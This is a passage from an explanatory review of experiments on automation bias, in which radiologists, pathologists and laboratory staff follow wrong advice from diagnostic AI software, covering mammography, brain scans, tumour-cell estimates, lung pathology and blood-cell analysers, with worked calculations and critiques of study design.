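The order of the rounds could also explain both results, because every reader did the unaided round first. If the readers had for any reason become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as they did. The eye tracking is some evidence against this, because the readers' search changed only on cases where the program was wrong. Starting half of the readers with AI would have been a better safeguard against this problem.

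Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists the limits the researchers give: few correctly unmarked cases, a single company's software, and readers with little practice using AI. The researchers suggest that companies should concentrate on reducing misses, since readers can dismiss false marks. The simplest way is to lower the threshold for marking a region, but that gives readers more marks to check. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

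### Milan: altered advice, with and without heatmaps

Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested whether heatmaps make wrong AI advice easier to resist. A heatmap explains the software's output by colouring the parts of an image that most influenced it. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, half of them with cancer, in three phases at least a month apart. They read alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

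In some cases the radiologists saw the advice before deciding. In others they gave their own reading first and could then revise it.

| | AI alone | AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Saw wrong advice first and followed it | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Read first, then revised towards wrong advice | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The top row may overstate deference. The altered advice was only one category off, so a radiologist could have chosen the same wrong category unprompted and still been counted as following the AI. The bottom row is a better measure of deference because it covers radiologists who had just given the right answer and then abandoned it.

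As in the Cologne experiment, wrong advice misled experienced radiologists less. When they saw the advice first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of the altered cases and the two most experienced in 30.0%. Each figure comes from only two people, so they add little to the Cologne results, which came from 27.

Heatmaps appear to halve the rate of error, but the order of the phases could explain some or all of that. Every radiologist used the heatmaps last. By then they had seen each mammogram twice and had read 200 examinations with a program that was often slightly wrong. They may have recognised some images or learned to distrust the program. A month's break makes a particular mammogram harder to remember but does much less to reduce distrust of the program.

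The size of the effect is also uncertain. From the raw counts, the odds of following wrong advice with heatmaps were 0.38 times the odds without them. The study's adjusted model gives 0.56, a weaker effect.

The team could have checked for an effect of order by giving three of the six radiologists the heatmaps in the second phase and the other three in the last. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) varied the order in a similar way for 51 Hungarian school students who looked for arthritis in knee X-rays. They randomly assigned each student to work with AI in either the first or the second session, and found no sign that the order mattered. This is mildly reassuring, but school students working in two sessions are a poor guide to how order would affect radiologists working in three.

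The Hungarian study raises the question of how researchers know that the AI was wrong. The students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI when scored against the labels in a public database. One radiologist and two trainees then regraded the same 50 X-rays and judged 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Cologne and Milan studies both scored radiologists against a "correct" category on a scale where competent readers can disagree about neighbouring categories. The Nottingham study used pathology results or three years of follow-up, so its finding about missed cancers is the most reliable of the three, despite the study's small size.

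### Brain scans and broken bones

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in Munich on detecting aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI program. The program raised at least one false alarm on ten of the scans and gave only correct findings on the other ten. Each reader had the program's help with half of the scans in the first session and with the other half in the second, at least four weeks later. This design avoids the problem of order in the Nottingham and Milan experiments.

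The false alarms swayed the three least experienced readers, who had worked in neuroradiology for a year at most. They rated 19 of 30 harmless spots as certainly not an aneurysm without AI but only seven with it, and the number of follow-up MRI scans they recommended rose from nine to 21. The three certified neuroradiologists rated 19 of 30 as certainly harmless both with and without AI.

When the program was right, it raised the share of aneurysms that the same beginners found from 69% to 100%. Beginners were the readers it both misled and helped the most, so a hospital that kept it from them to protect them from false alarms would lose that benefit.

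Kim and colleagues did not test scans on which the program had missed an aneurysm. This is a serious gap because many of the readers assumed that the program's makers had tuned it to miss very little, and showed little concern about what it might overlook. The Nottingham readers had far more experience than the Munich beginners and still overlooked many of the cancers that their program missed. Experience seems to protect radiologists better against a false mark than against a missing one, because a false mark gives them something specific to examine and reject.

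Rainey, Bond and colleagues studied radiographers rather than radiologists in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025). In an online survey, 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers each judged three examinations, drawn at random from a set of 21 arm and hand X-rays. They answered unaided, answered again after seeing a heatmap, and then saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

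After all the feedback, accuracy rose 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell 4.8 points where it was wrong. Wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammography experiments, perhaps because everyone had to commit to an answer first. But the test was also much less like clinical work. Forty participants took it on a mobile phone, and average unaided accuracy was barely better than chance.

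### Wrong advice from a colleague

Radiologists also follow wrong advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. If that holds for screening, these experiments partly measure ordinary deference to a second opinion, and the fair comparison is between AI and a colleague who also makes mistakes.

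In a French experiment reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists mammograms from 220 women, with marks made by either an AI program or another radiologist. After adjustment for whether the previous reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from AI as when it came from a radiologist. The radiologists corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew whether AI or a radiologist had made the previous reading, compared with 13.6% when they did not.

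This is evidence against the idea that radiologists trust machines blindly. But most of the advantage came from rejecting the program's false alarms, which the Nottingham readers also did well. The extra suspicion also led the radiologists to dismiss 13 correct marks by the AI. Their final accuracy was lower after a reading by AI (80.8%) than after one by a human (85.0%), because the program raised more false alarms.

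### How large the gain must be

A short calculation shows how much a program must help readers with the cancers it flags to make up for those they miss because of it. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the AI misses, *d* the drop in readers' sensitivity on those cancers, and *g* the gain in their sensitivity on the cancers that the AI flags. Readers find more cancers overall if the gains outweigh the losses:

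(1 − m) × g > m × d

Dividing both sides by (1 − m) gives the gain that the program must deliver:

g > (m × d) ÷ (1 − m)

Suppose the AI misses 10% of cancers and readers' detection rate for those falls by 32 percentage points, as in Nottingham. Then *g*, the gain in detection rate for cancers the AI flags, must exceed 0.10 × 0.32 ÷ 0.90, or about 3.6 percentage points. Out of 1,000 cancers, the AI misses 100, and readers miss 32 of those that they would have found alone. To make up for this, they must find at least 32 more of the 900 that the AI flags.

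| Share of cancers the AI misses | Gain needed if readers lose 16 points | Gain needed if readers lose 32 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 4.0 points | 8.0 points |
| 35% | 8.6 points | 17.2 points |

The bottom row matches the Nottingham test set, where the program missed 14 of 40 cancers. Even a very useful program could do more harm than good on such a set, so an experiment that deliberately includes many errors can't show whether the program helps in practice.

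The 3.6 points are an illustration, not an estimate for any real service. The 32-point drop is a difference between medians, based on ten readers and 14 selected cancers, but the formula strictly needs averages. The formula also ignores false alarms and counts a slow-growing tumour the same as a dangerous one. Still, the required gain is modest if the AI misses few cancers. In the MASAI trial, measured sensitivity was 6.7 points higher with AI, so any losses on low-scoring cancers were smaller than the gains elsewhere.

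The two inputs may also depend on each other. As programs improve, *m* falls, but readers who seldom see a mistake may check less carefully, so *d* may rise.

### Unrealistic error rates

A radiologist could fairly object that no hospital would buy software that is wrong as often as the programs in these experiments.

| Experiment | Readers | Cases with wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Cologne, mammograms | 27 | 12 of 40 |
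| Nottingham, mammograms | 10 | 28 of 60 |
| Milan, mammograms | 6 | 60 of 200 altered |
| Munich, brain scans | 9 | 10 of 20 |
| Online survey, arm and hand X-rays | 94 | 9 of 21 |

The objection is right about how often harm would occur. Suppose a service screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer, and its software misses 10% of the cancers. The software then gives eight women with cancer a false all-clear. If readers' sensitivity for those eight drops by 32 percentage points, they miss two or three cancers they would otherwise have found. It would therefore be a serious mistake to read "accuracy fell to 20%" as a forecast for screening.

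The experiments were meant to measure what readers do when the software fails, not how often it fails. A high error rate should, if anything, make readers more suspicious. The radiographers' average trust in the AI fell from about 4 out of 5 to a little over 3 over just three examinations, although nobody told them which of its diagnoses were wrong. A radiologist whose software has been right for months has much less reason to doubt it. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance might overlook a change after a software update.

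This reply is plausible, but it is unproven because none of the five experiments varied the error rate. Other differences between the experiments and the clinic could bias the results in either direction. Kim and colleagues suspect that their readers searched more thoroughly than usual because they knew they were looking for aneurysms. But the cancers that a program misses in a selected test set may be unusually subtle, and a radiologist who is unsure has more reason to accept advice. A hospital could settle much of this by adding a few test cases with known AI errors to its ordinary worklist at realistic intervals.

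### Reading first, uncertainty, heatmaps and training

The most popular remedy is to have radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's. Pesapane's team recommends it, but their results give it little support. Radiologists followed wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it first and in 61 of 180 when they had already read the images. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. So reading first may make radiologists defer less without making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

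Reading the scan without AI first also takes time. The Munich readers looked at the program's marks before the scan itself and needed 136 seconds on average instead of 179. A hospital that required a full unaided reading first would probably lose much of that saving, but it would have a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's advice. It could then count how often radiologists changed a right answer to a wrong one because of that advice.

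A record of how readers revise their assessments after seeing AI advice is most useful if it includes the reason for each change. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a category because the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A change in confidence alone is more worrying, since the trainee has become surer without seeing anything new.

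Another remedy is to show how confident the software is. This can work only if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and in the radiography study the AI was 99.3% confident in one of its wrong diagnoses. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested this remedy on breast cancer decisions. Low AI confidence made clinicians less likely to agree with the AI, as intended, but high confidence slightly worsened their performance. Outside radiology, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a small test in which five medical experts classified blood cells. Although they could see the program's uncertainty scores, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong.

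Sorting AI results into broad categories of reliability may work better than showing radiologists a percentage. At a radiology conference that ended in December 2026, Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital presented a system that sorts the AI's mammogram results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain group that radiologists should judge for themselves. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that sensitivity was 95% with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity did not differ significantly. This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, but the test set was very unlike screening: only about two thirds of the all-clears that radiologists gave without AI were correct, whereas almost all are in real screening. Bahl says larger reader studies are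 still needed.

The evidence on heatmaps is contradictory. In Milan, they coincided with a large improvement. In the radiography study, accuracy on X-rays with an abnormality fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heatmap, and recovered only when they saw the AI's diagnosis. The invented system in Cologne also had a heatmap, according to the picture captions in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but radiologists still followed its wrong advice. In a German study of chest X-rays described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, visual annotations clearly helped doctors from other specialties but helped radiologists only slightly.

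Sánchez gives reason for caution about heatmaps, which are approximations that a separate calculation produces after the prediction. Tiny alterations to the image can change a heatmap, and a convincing one may raise trust without helping anyone tell right predictions from wrong ones. Heatmaps are also better at exposing false alarms than missed tumours. If the software calls a scan suspicious and the bright patch lies over a harmless fold of skin, the radiologist can see the mistake, but if the software overlooks a tumour, the heatmap leaves it uncoloured like other areas the software didn't flag.

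Almost everyone recommends training, but it has the weakest evidence. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received seriously wrong suggestions from a language model in half of their written cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group that received unaltered suggestions. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with 15 mammograms, tested much shorter training. Radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, while a control group watched nothing. Whichever video they had seen, they tended to follow the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong.

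## Experiments on pathologists working with AI

Pathologists often have to estimate a quantity, whereas the radiologists in the mammography experiments mostly had to choose a category. AI advice can therefore move a pathologist's estimate partway toward the AI's, even if the pathologist never decides to accept the advice.

### Estimating the share of tumour cells

Before a laboratory tests a tumour for mutations, a pathologist looks at a thin stained slice of the tissue and estimates what percentage of its cells are tumour cells. Genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour DNA to work reliably, which is 25% for direct DNA sequencing.

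Overestimating the share of tumour cells in a sample usually does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose that only 20% of the cells are tumour cells, and each carries a mutation on one of its two copies of a gene. Then only 10% of the copies in the sample have the mutation, and a genetic test may miss it. If the pathologist had estimated 30%, doctors would have no reason to doubt the negative result and might choose the wrong treatment.

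Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells by eye. This is hard because the percentage refers to the number of cells, not the area they cover, and inflammatory cells are much smaller than the cells of many tumours. Tumour cells can therefore fill half of an image but make up far less than half of its cells.

Software can help pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist computer-aided diagnostic scoring of tumor cell fraction*, asked 69 pathologists at a Swiss seminar to assess ten regions of bowel cancer tissue, first alone and then with a program's estimate and a coloured overlay. The typical deviation from a manual count fell from 9.9 to 5.8 percentage points, and this improvement held when the program was slightly off. The pathologists also agreed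 more with each other, but that alone would prove little, since people who move towards the same number agree more even if it is wrong.

### The experiment with 28 experts

Rosbach and colleagues studied larger errors. They recruited 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, and showed them 20 images of breast and bowel cancer tissue. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each image, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with it. In each round they assessed half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

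The researchers trained a real AI program on one collection of breast cancer images, then also used it on images from two other collections. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the others. The table shows how far, on average, the experts' estimates were from the reference value.

| | Average error alone | Average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
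| Countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

The overall improvement of about 2.4 points was statistically significant. But everyone worked alone first, as in the Nottingham experiment, so practice may explain some of it. No group repeated the task without AI, which is a serious gap. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and without such a group it is hard to tell the AI's influence from ordinary inconsistency.

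### When moving halfway is reasonable

A weight of advice of 0.5 means that a pathologist moved halfway from the first estimate to the AI's. That is a good policy if the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. Suppose each is typically off by 14 points, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Their errors will sometimes cancel out, so the average of the two estimates is typically off by only about 10 points (14 ÷ √2). If one is more accurate than the other, it deserves more weight. With *h* for the pathologist's typical error and *a* for the AI's, the best weight to give the AI is:

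best weight = h² ÷ (h² + a²)

If the AI's typical error is twice the pathologist's, the best adjustment is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, of the way toward the AI's estimate. A pathologist who still moves halfway will on average do worse than one who ignores the AI.

A weight of 0.5 can also do harm in a single case, especially near a threshold. If a pathologist correctly estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the sample wrongly passes the 25% requirement for sequencing. Settling on 70% when the correct figure is 60% would not affect that decision.

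The experts' average score was 0.51, but Rosbach and colleagues calculated it with a modified formula that ignores the direction of movement:

reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This keeps every score between 0 and 1. But a pathologist who starts at 40%, sees 60% and ends at 30% has moved away from the advice and still scores 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25. The initial estimates were two weeks old, so even experts who ignored the AI would have scored above zero, and the 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence.

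A second analysis took direction into account and gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate 0.55. This result may also be partly an artefact. An expert who ignores an accurate AI and looks at the image again will tend to give a similar estimate to the AI's, because both estimates are based on the same cells.

The experts seemed to tell good advice from bad. The AI's advice had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. A second look at the image may account for some of this difference. Still, 0.30 is a lot of weight for advice that was worse than the expert's estimate.

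### Time pressure, experience and confidence

The countdown raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. This may have been sensible, because the experts' unaided estimates were worse when they had to hurry, but it could also reflect poor judgment under stress. If the AI's typical error was 14 points, the formula for the best weight gives 0.48 without the countdown, when the experts' average error was 13.6 points, and 0.54 with it, when their average error was 15.3 points. The 14 points are invented, so the match with the observed scores isn't evidence that the experts chose the best weight, but the example shows that a rise of this size can be rational.

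Time pressure matters more if it makes people accept bad advice in particular, but the evidence that it does is weak. The experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but the errors varied so much that chance could easily explain the gap.

The countdown also differed from the time pressure in a hospital, which, as the researchers acknowledge, comes from the number of specimens waiting. The image blurred after three quarters of the ten seconds had passed, although the experts could still enter an answer after time ran out.

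More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The researchers sorted them into four bands of experience, and each step up was associated with a 0.06 drop in reliance, or 0.18 between those with under five years' experience and those with over 15. However, only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest band. Lower reliance is not always better, since an experienced pathologist may also ignore good advice.

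Experts who were more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident when working with it relied on it more. In the second case, agreeing with the AI may have raised their confidence rather than the other way around, because they rated their confidence after giving each estimate.

### How the researchers calculated the 7%

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) counted outright reversals by treating an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of the 25% threshold. The experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases were 6.8% of the 560 estimates made with AI, which is the source of the widely quoted 7%.

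So these switches did slightly more harm than good, though chance could explain a gap of nine. This is compatible with the fall in average error. For example, if the true share is 24%, an expert who moves from 10% to 27% is much closer to the truth but now on the wrong side of the cutoff.

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the pathologist was wrong from the start and those where the AI was right and gave no bad advice to follow. Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, wrongly describes it as seven out of every 100 cases in which the pathologist had initially been right.

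It would be more useful to know how often experts gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. The researchers don't report this, but we can estimate a rough minimum from their numbers. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images, so it was probably on the wrong side of the cutoff for ten at most. With 28 estimates per image, that makes 280 estimates. Experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of them, which is 14% if they had been right about all 280 when working alone, and more if they hadn't. If the program was on the wrong side for only four images, the share was at least 38 of 112, or 34%. Some of these switches would have happened without AI, through ordinary inconsistency.

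Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%, and take this as a sign that the effect is robust. This is weak support, because such rates depend heavily on how often each system was wrong.

### The lung pathology trial

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower harm from a program called PulmoFoundation. Eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou, China, each read 658 cases twice, once with the program's diagnosis and once without it, with a four-week break in between. The order was randomly assigned, so practice can't explain the results as easily as in the tumour-cell experiment.

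The pathologists answered four kinds of question, such as whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there from another organ. One set of cases was frozen sections, which pathologists normally read within minutes while the patient is still in surgery. The pathologists had no time limit per case in the trial, so it provides little evidence about the effects of time pressure.

With AI, the pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%. The four junior pathologists gained 12.5 percentage points, and the four senior ones gained 4.4. Median reading time fell from 95 to 76 seconds.

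The program alone was right 97.7% of the time, so the pathologists would have done better by accepting all its answers. In 344 readings they were wrong even though the correct diagnosis was on the screen, a much larger loss than any caused by following bad advice. However, the program's developers had relied heavily on slides from the same hospital, so it may be less accurate elsewhere. On a related task, telling primary from metastatic tumours in surgical specimens, its AUC was about 0.09 lower at one outside hospital and 0.12 lower at another.

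The trial produced 5,264 pairs of readings, each by the same pathologist on the same case. In 477 pairs (9.1%), the pathologist was wrong without AI and right with it. In 32 pairs (0.6%), the pathologist was right without AI and wrong with it. The program was right in 20 of those 32, so the pathologist can't have been following a wrong answer from it in those cases. The other 12 (0.2% of all pairs) are the closest counterpart to the 38 switches in the tumour-cell experiment.

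| | Tumour-cell experiment | Lung trial |
|---|---|---|
| Readings with AI | 560 | 5,264 |
| AI wrong | Not reported | 120 |
| AI wrong, pathologist right without it | Not reported | 34 |
| Of these, pathologist gave the AI's wrong answer | 38 | 12 |
| Share of all readings with AI | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Share of readings where the AI was wrong and the pathologist right without it | Probably at least 14% | 35% |

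The 7% and the 0.6% therefore can't be compared as measures of deference. They count different things, and both depend on how often the AI was wrong. A short calculation separates the AI's error rate from the pathologists' behaviour:

share of readings harmed = share where the AI is wrong and the pathologist would be right × share of those where the pathologist follows the AI

In the lung trial, the harm rate is 0.65% × 35%, or about 0.2%. If wrong advice were ten times as common and the pathologists behaved the same way, the rate would be about 2.3%. The low rate reflects well on this program at this hospital, but it isn't evidence that pathologists resist bad advice. The Milan mammography rates of about a third in AuntMinnieEurope also count only cases with wrong advice, so they are more comparable to the 35% than to the 0.6%.

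The 35% figure comes from 34 readings of at most 15 cases, so the true share could easily be 20% or 50%.

### When the pathologist and the AI are both wrong

In the lung trial, the pathologists' unaided diagnoses were wrong in 17% of all readings, but in 72% (86 of 120) of the readings where the program was wrong. The program tended to fail on cases that pathologists also found hard, so they were least reliable where its answers needed correcting. When shown the program's wrong answer, they got only four of those 86 readings right.

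In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) examine what they call false confirmation, in which a wrong AI estimate supports a person's own wrong estimate. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 30%, a pathologist estimates 45% and the AI gives 50%. The pathologist may stop doubting their estimate because the AI's is similar.

They analysed estimates from the same 28 experts and kept only cases where both the first and the final estimate were more than five points off. They then compared cases where the AI was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, and wrong in the same direction, with cases where it was further away.

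| | AI close to the expert and wrong in the same direction | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts gave the AI more weight when it shared their mistake, and were more confident in the result. This fits false confirmation, but the evidence is only moderate. When two estimates are close, it is hard to tell statistically which one influenced the final answer. The researchers also left out every case where the expert ended up within five points of the truth, so the analysis can't show how often misleading agreement stopped an expert from correcting a mistake.

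It is reasonable for pathologists to be more confident when the AI agrees with them, because two independent estimates that agree are more likely to be right than either one alone. But the estimates may not be independent. The same feature of a slide, such as uneven staining, can mislead both the pathologist and the AI, and the pathologist cannot tell from the match alone whether this has happened.

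With the countdown, an expert's agreement with the AI was linked somewhat less strongly to how close the AI was to the expert's first estimate, with a coefficient of 0.56 compared with 0.65 without the countdown. The researchers had expected the countdown to make false confirmation worse. They suggest that hurried experts relied on the AI whether or not its estimate matched their own.

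## Blood tests: cell-sorting software and a hospital sepsis alert

A laboratory scientist checking cell-sorting software can look at the same cells it labelled. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has no image to check, only a score calculated from blood results and the rest of the patient's record. Staff using the cell-sorting software may accept a wrong label without looking closely, as radiologists and pathologists sometimes do, while the bigger worry with the sepsis alert is that staff will stop responding to it.

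### From the smear to the cell count

Machines count the cells in most blood samples without photographing them. When a count breaks one of the laboratory's review rules, someone makes a smear by spreading a drop of the blood on a glass slide and staining it. A digital analyser finds the white cells on the smear, photographs each one and uses a neural network to propose a class for it. A laboratory scientist checks the images on a screen, corrects any misclassified cells and approves the result. The doctor who ordered the test receives a figure for each type of cell.

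*A critical analysis of CellaVision systems in the modern hematology laboratory* (Panozzo, Ramnarain and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of one of the main makes of cell-sorting software. In a set of about 52,000 cells, the software's proposed labels were right for 96% of neutrophils and 96% of lymphocytes, the two most common white cells, but for only 66% of eosinophils and 62% of basophils, which are much rarer. Danish researchers have questioned whether anyone needs to check the neutrophils at all. In 4,354 samples, the unchecked counts identified 97.7% of the patients who had too few neutrophils. A laboratory could release such neutrophil counts as preliminary results without anyone checking them.

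### Accuracy on rare cells

The rare cells matter most, because a few of them can be an early sign of leukaemia. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification*, tested an analyser made by the Chinese company Mindray, which employs some of the researchers, on 104 smears with 19,174 cells. Three senior experts decided the correct class of each cell, and 15 other specialists sorted the same cells. The specialists classified between 84.8% and 97.6% of the cells correctly. The software scored 96.0%, higher than all but one of them.

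This overall figure depends mainly on cells that are easy to classify. Normal white cells made up 16,020 of the total, so a program that got all of them right and every abnormal cell wrong would still score 83.6%. The results for each type of abnormal cell are more useful.

| Cell type | Share of these cells that the software found | Share of its labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleated red cells (immature red cells) | 99.1% | 96.8% |
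| Blasts (very immature cells, a possible sign of leukaemia) | 94.2% | 90.6% |
| Myelocytes (immature white cells) | 70.7% | 91.6% |
| Reactive lymphocytes (often a response to infection) | 92.6% | 55.6% |
| Plasma cells (rare in blood) | 100% | 56.4% |

The right-hand column, which Xu and colleagues call accuracy, is the positive predictive value. The software found all 57 plasma cells, for example, but also put that label on 44 other cells. The 57 came from only four cases, so finding them all is weak evidence that the software rarely misses plasma cells.

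The software tended to place borderline cells at an earlier stage of development than the specialists did, which means more false alarms and fewer missed abnormal cells. It is often unclear which label was right. The software and the 15 specialists never all gave the same label to any of the set's 75 promyelocytes, an early form of white cell.

Software can do much worse on blood from people who have leukaemia. Kowald, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *The Diagnostic Performance of the Cellavision DC-1 Digital Morphology Analyser*, tested a small CellaVision analyser on 88 leukaemia smears. Of the 3,200 cells that reviewers classed as blasts, the software had labelled only 1,375 (43%) as blasts and 1,142 (36%) as lymphocytes. The published table gives a sensitivity of 86.4% for blasts, but that figure is the share of the software's blast labels that the reviewers agreed with (1,375 of 1,591).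 The reviewers were two students, so the exact figures need some caution.

A handful of blasts is enough reason for a laboratory to send a smear to an expert, so the software doesn't need to recognise every one. In an older study that Panozzo and colleagues describe, a larger CellaVision model detected blasts in all 34 patients with leukaemia or a related disease, although it tended to undercount them.

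Analysers can also sort cells from bone marrow, where blood cells form. Zini, Marra and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the Performance of Siemens Scopio Digital Morphology*, used one on 350 marrow samples during ordinary work at a hospital in Rome. Sixteen samples were too crowded with cells for the software to count. The software was least reliable on the samples with the most abnormal cells. In samples with less than 5% blasts, its blast percentages correlated closely with the experts' microscope counts (0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). In samples with more than 5%, the correlation was only 0.59, though it rose to 0.84 after experts corrected the labels. In 32 samples where experts had reported no obvious megakaryocytes, the large cells that make platelets, the software found between one and seven.

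Small errors matter near a diagnostic cutoff, as they did with the 25% threshold for tumour cells. Doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells, partly by checking whether these cells make up at least 10% of the marrow. In a count of 500 cells, two more plasma cells can raise the result from 9.6% to 10%. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) points out that a program may rate a cell 52% likely to be a plasma cell, yet show the scientist only the label "plasma cell".

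### Do laboratory staff accept wrong labels?

Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of how often laboratory staff accept wrong labels in their normal work. The test of uncertainty scores on blood cells included only five experts, too few to give a reliable rate. Gitau argues, without experimental evidence, that automation bias is likely because the specialists are short of time and an approved program seems authoritative.

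In *Artificial intelligence of digital morphology analyzers* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2023), ten technologists in Beijing and Shenzhen sorted cells from 102 smears, first with the software's proposals and then without them. Among the five junior technologists, 60.3% of abnormal-cell labels were correct without the software and 75.5% with it. Among the five more experienced ones, the figures were 71.5% and 86.0%. Practice can't explain the gain, because everyone used the software first. But the researchers shuffled the cells before the unaided round, which may have made it harder than normal work.

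The time the technologists took is more worrying. They spent 270 seconds on a smear without the software and 55 seconds with it. At about 200 cells per smear, 55 seconds allows little more than a quarter of a second per cell, which is too short to study each one. They probably scanned groups of similar images for any that stood out, which works for a cell that is obviously in the wrong group but less well for a blast that resembles a lymphocyte.

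The results for abnormal lymphocytes, which the software handled badly, hint faintly at harm. The junior technologists labelled these cells correctly 47.7% of the time without the software and 46.5% with it. Two of the five accounted for the drop, which is far too small to show that the software misled them.

Panozzo and colleagues also describe a before-and-after study at a veterans' hospital in Kansas City. After the laboratory adopted a digital analyser, staff reported blasts on 20% of the smears that needed a manual count, up from 5.6%. The study's author thinks staff were catching small numbers of blasts they used to miss. They may also have been accepting false labels from the software, and nobody can tell without an independent check of the smears. The software had a false-positive rate of 91.7% for schistocytes, torn red cells that can signal a dangerous blood disorder, and the author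 worried that this could lead to unnecessary tests.

Laboratories could settle the question themselves. The analyser in Rome records every label that staff change. If an expert re-read a sample of smears without seeing the labels, the laboratory could count the wrong labels that staff had left unchanged.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gave fixed weights to items in the patient's record, including antibiotics. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the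 model before outside researchers had tested it properly.

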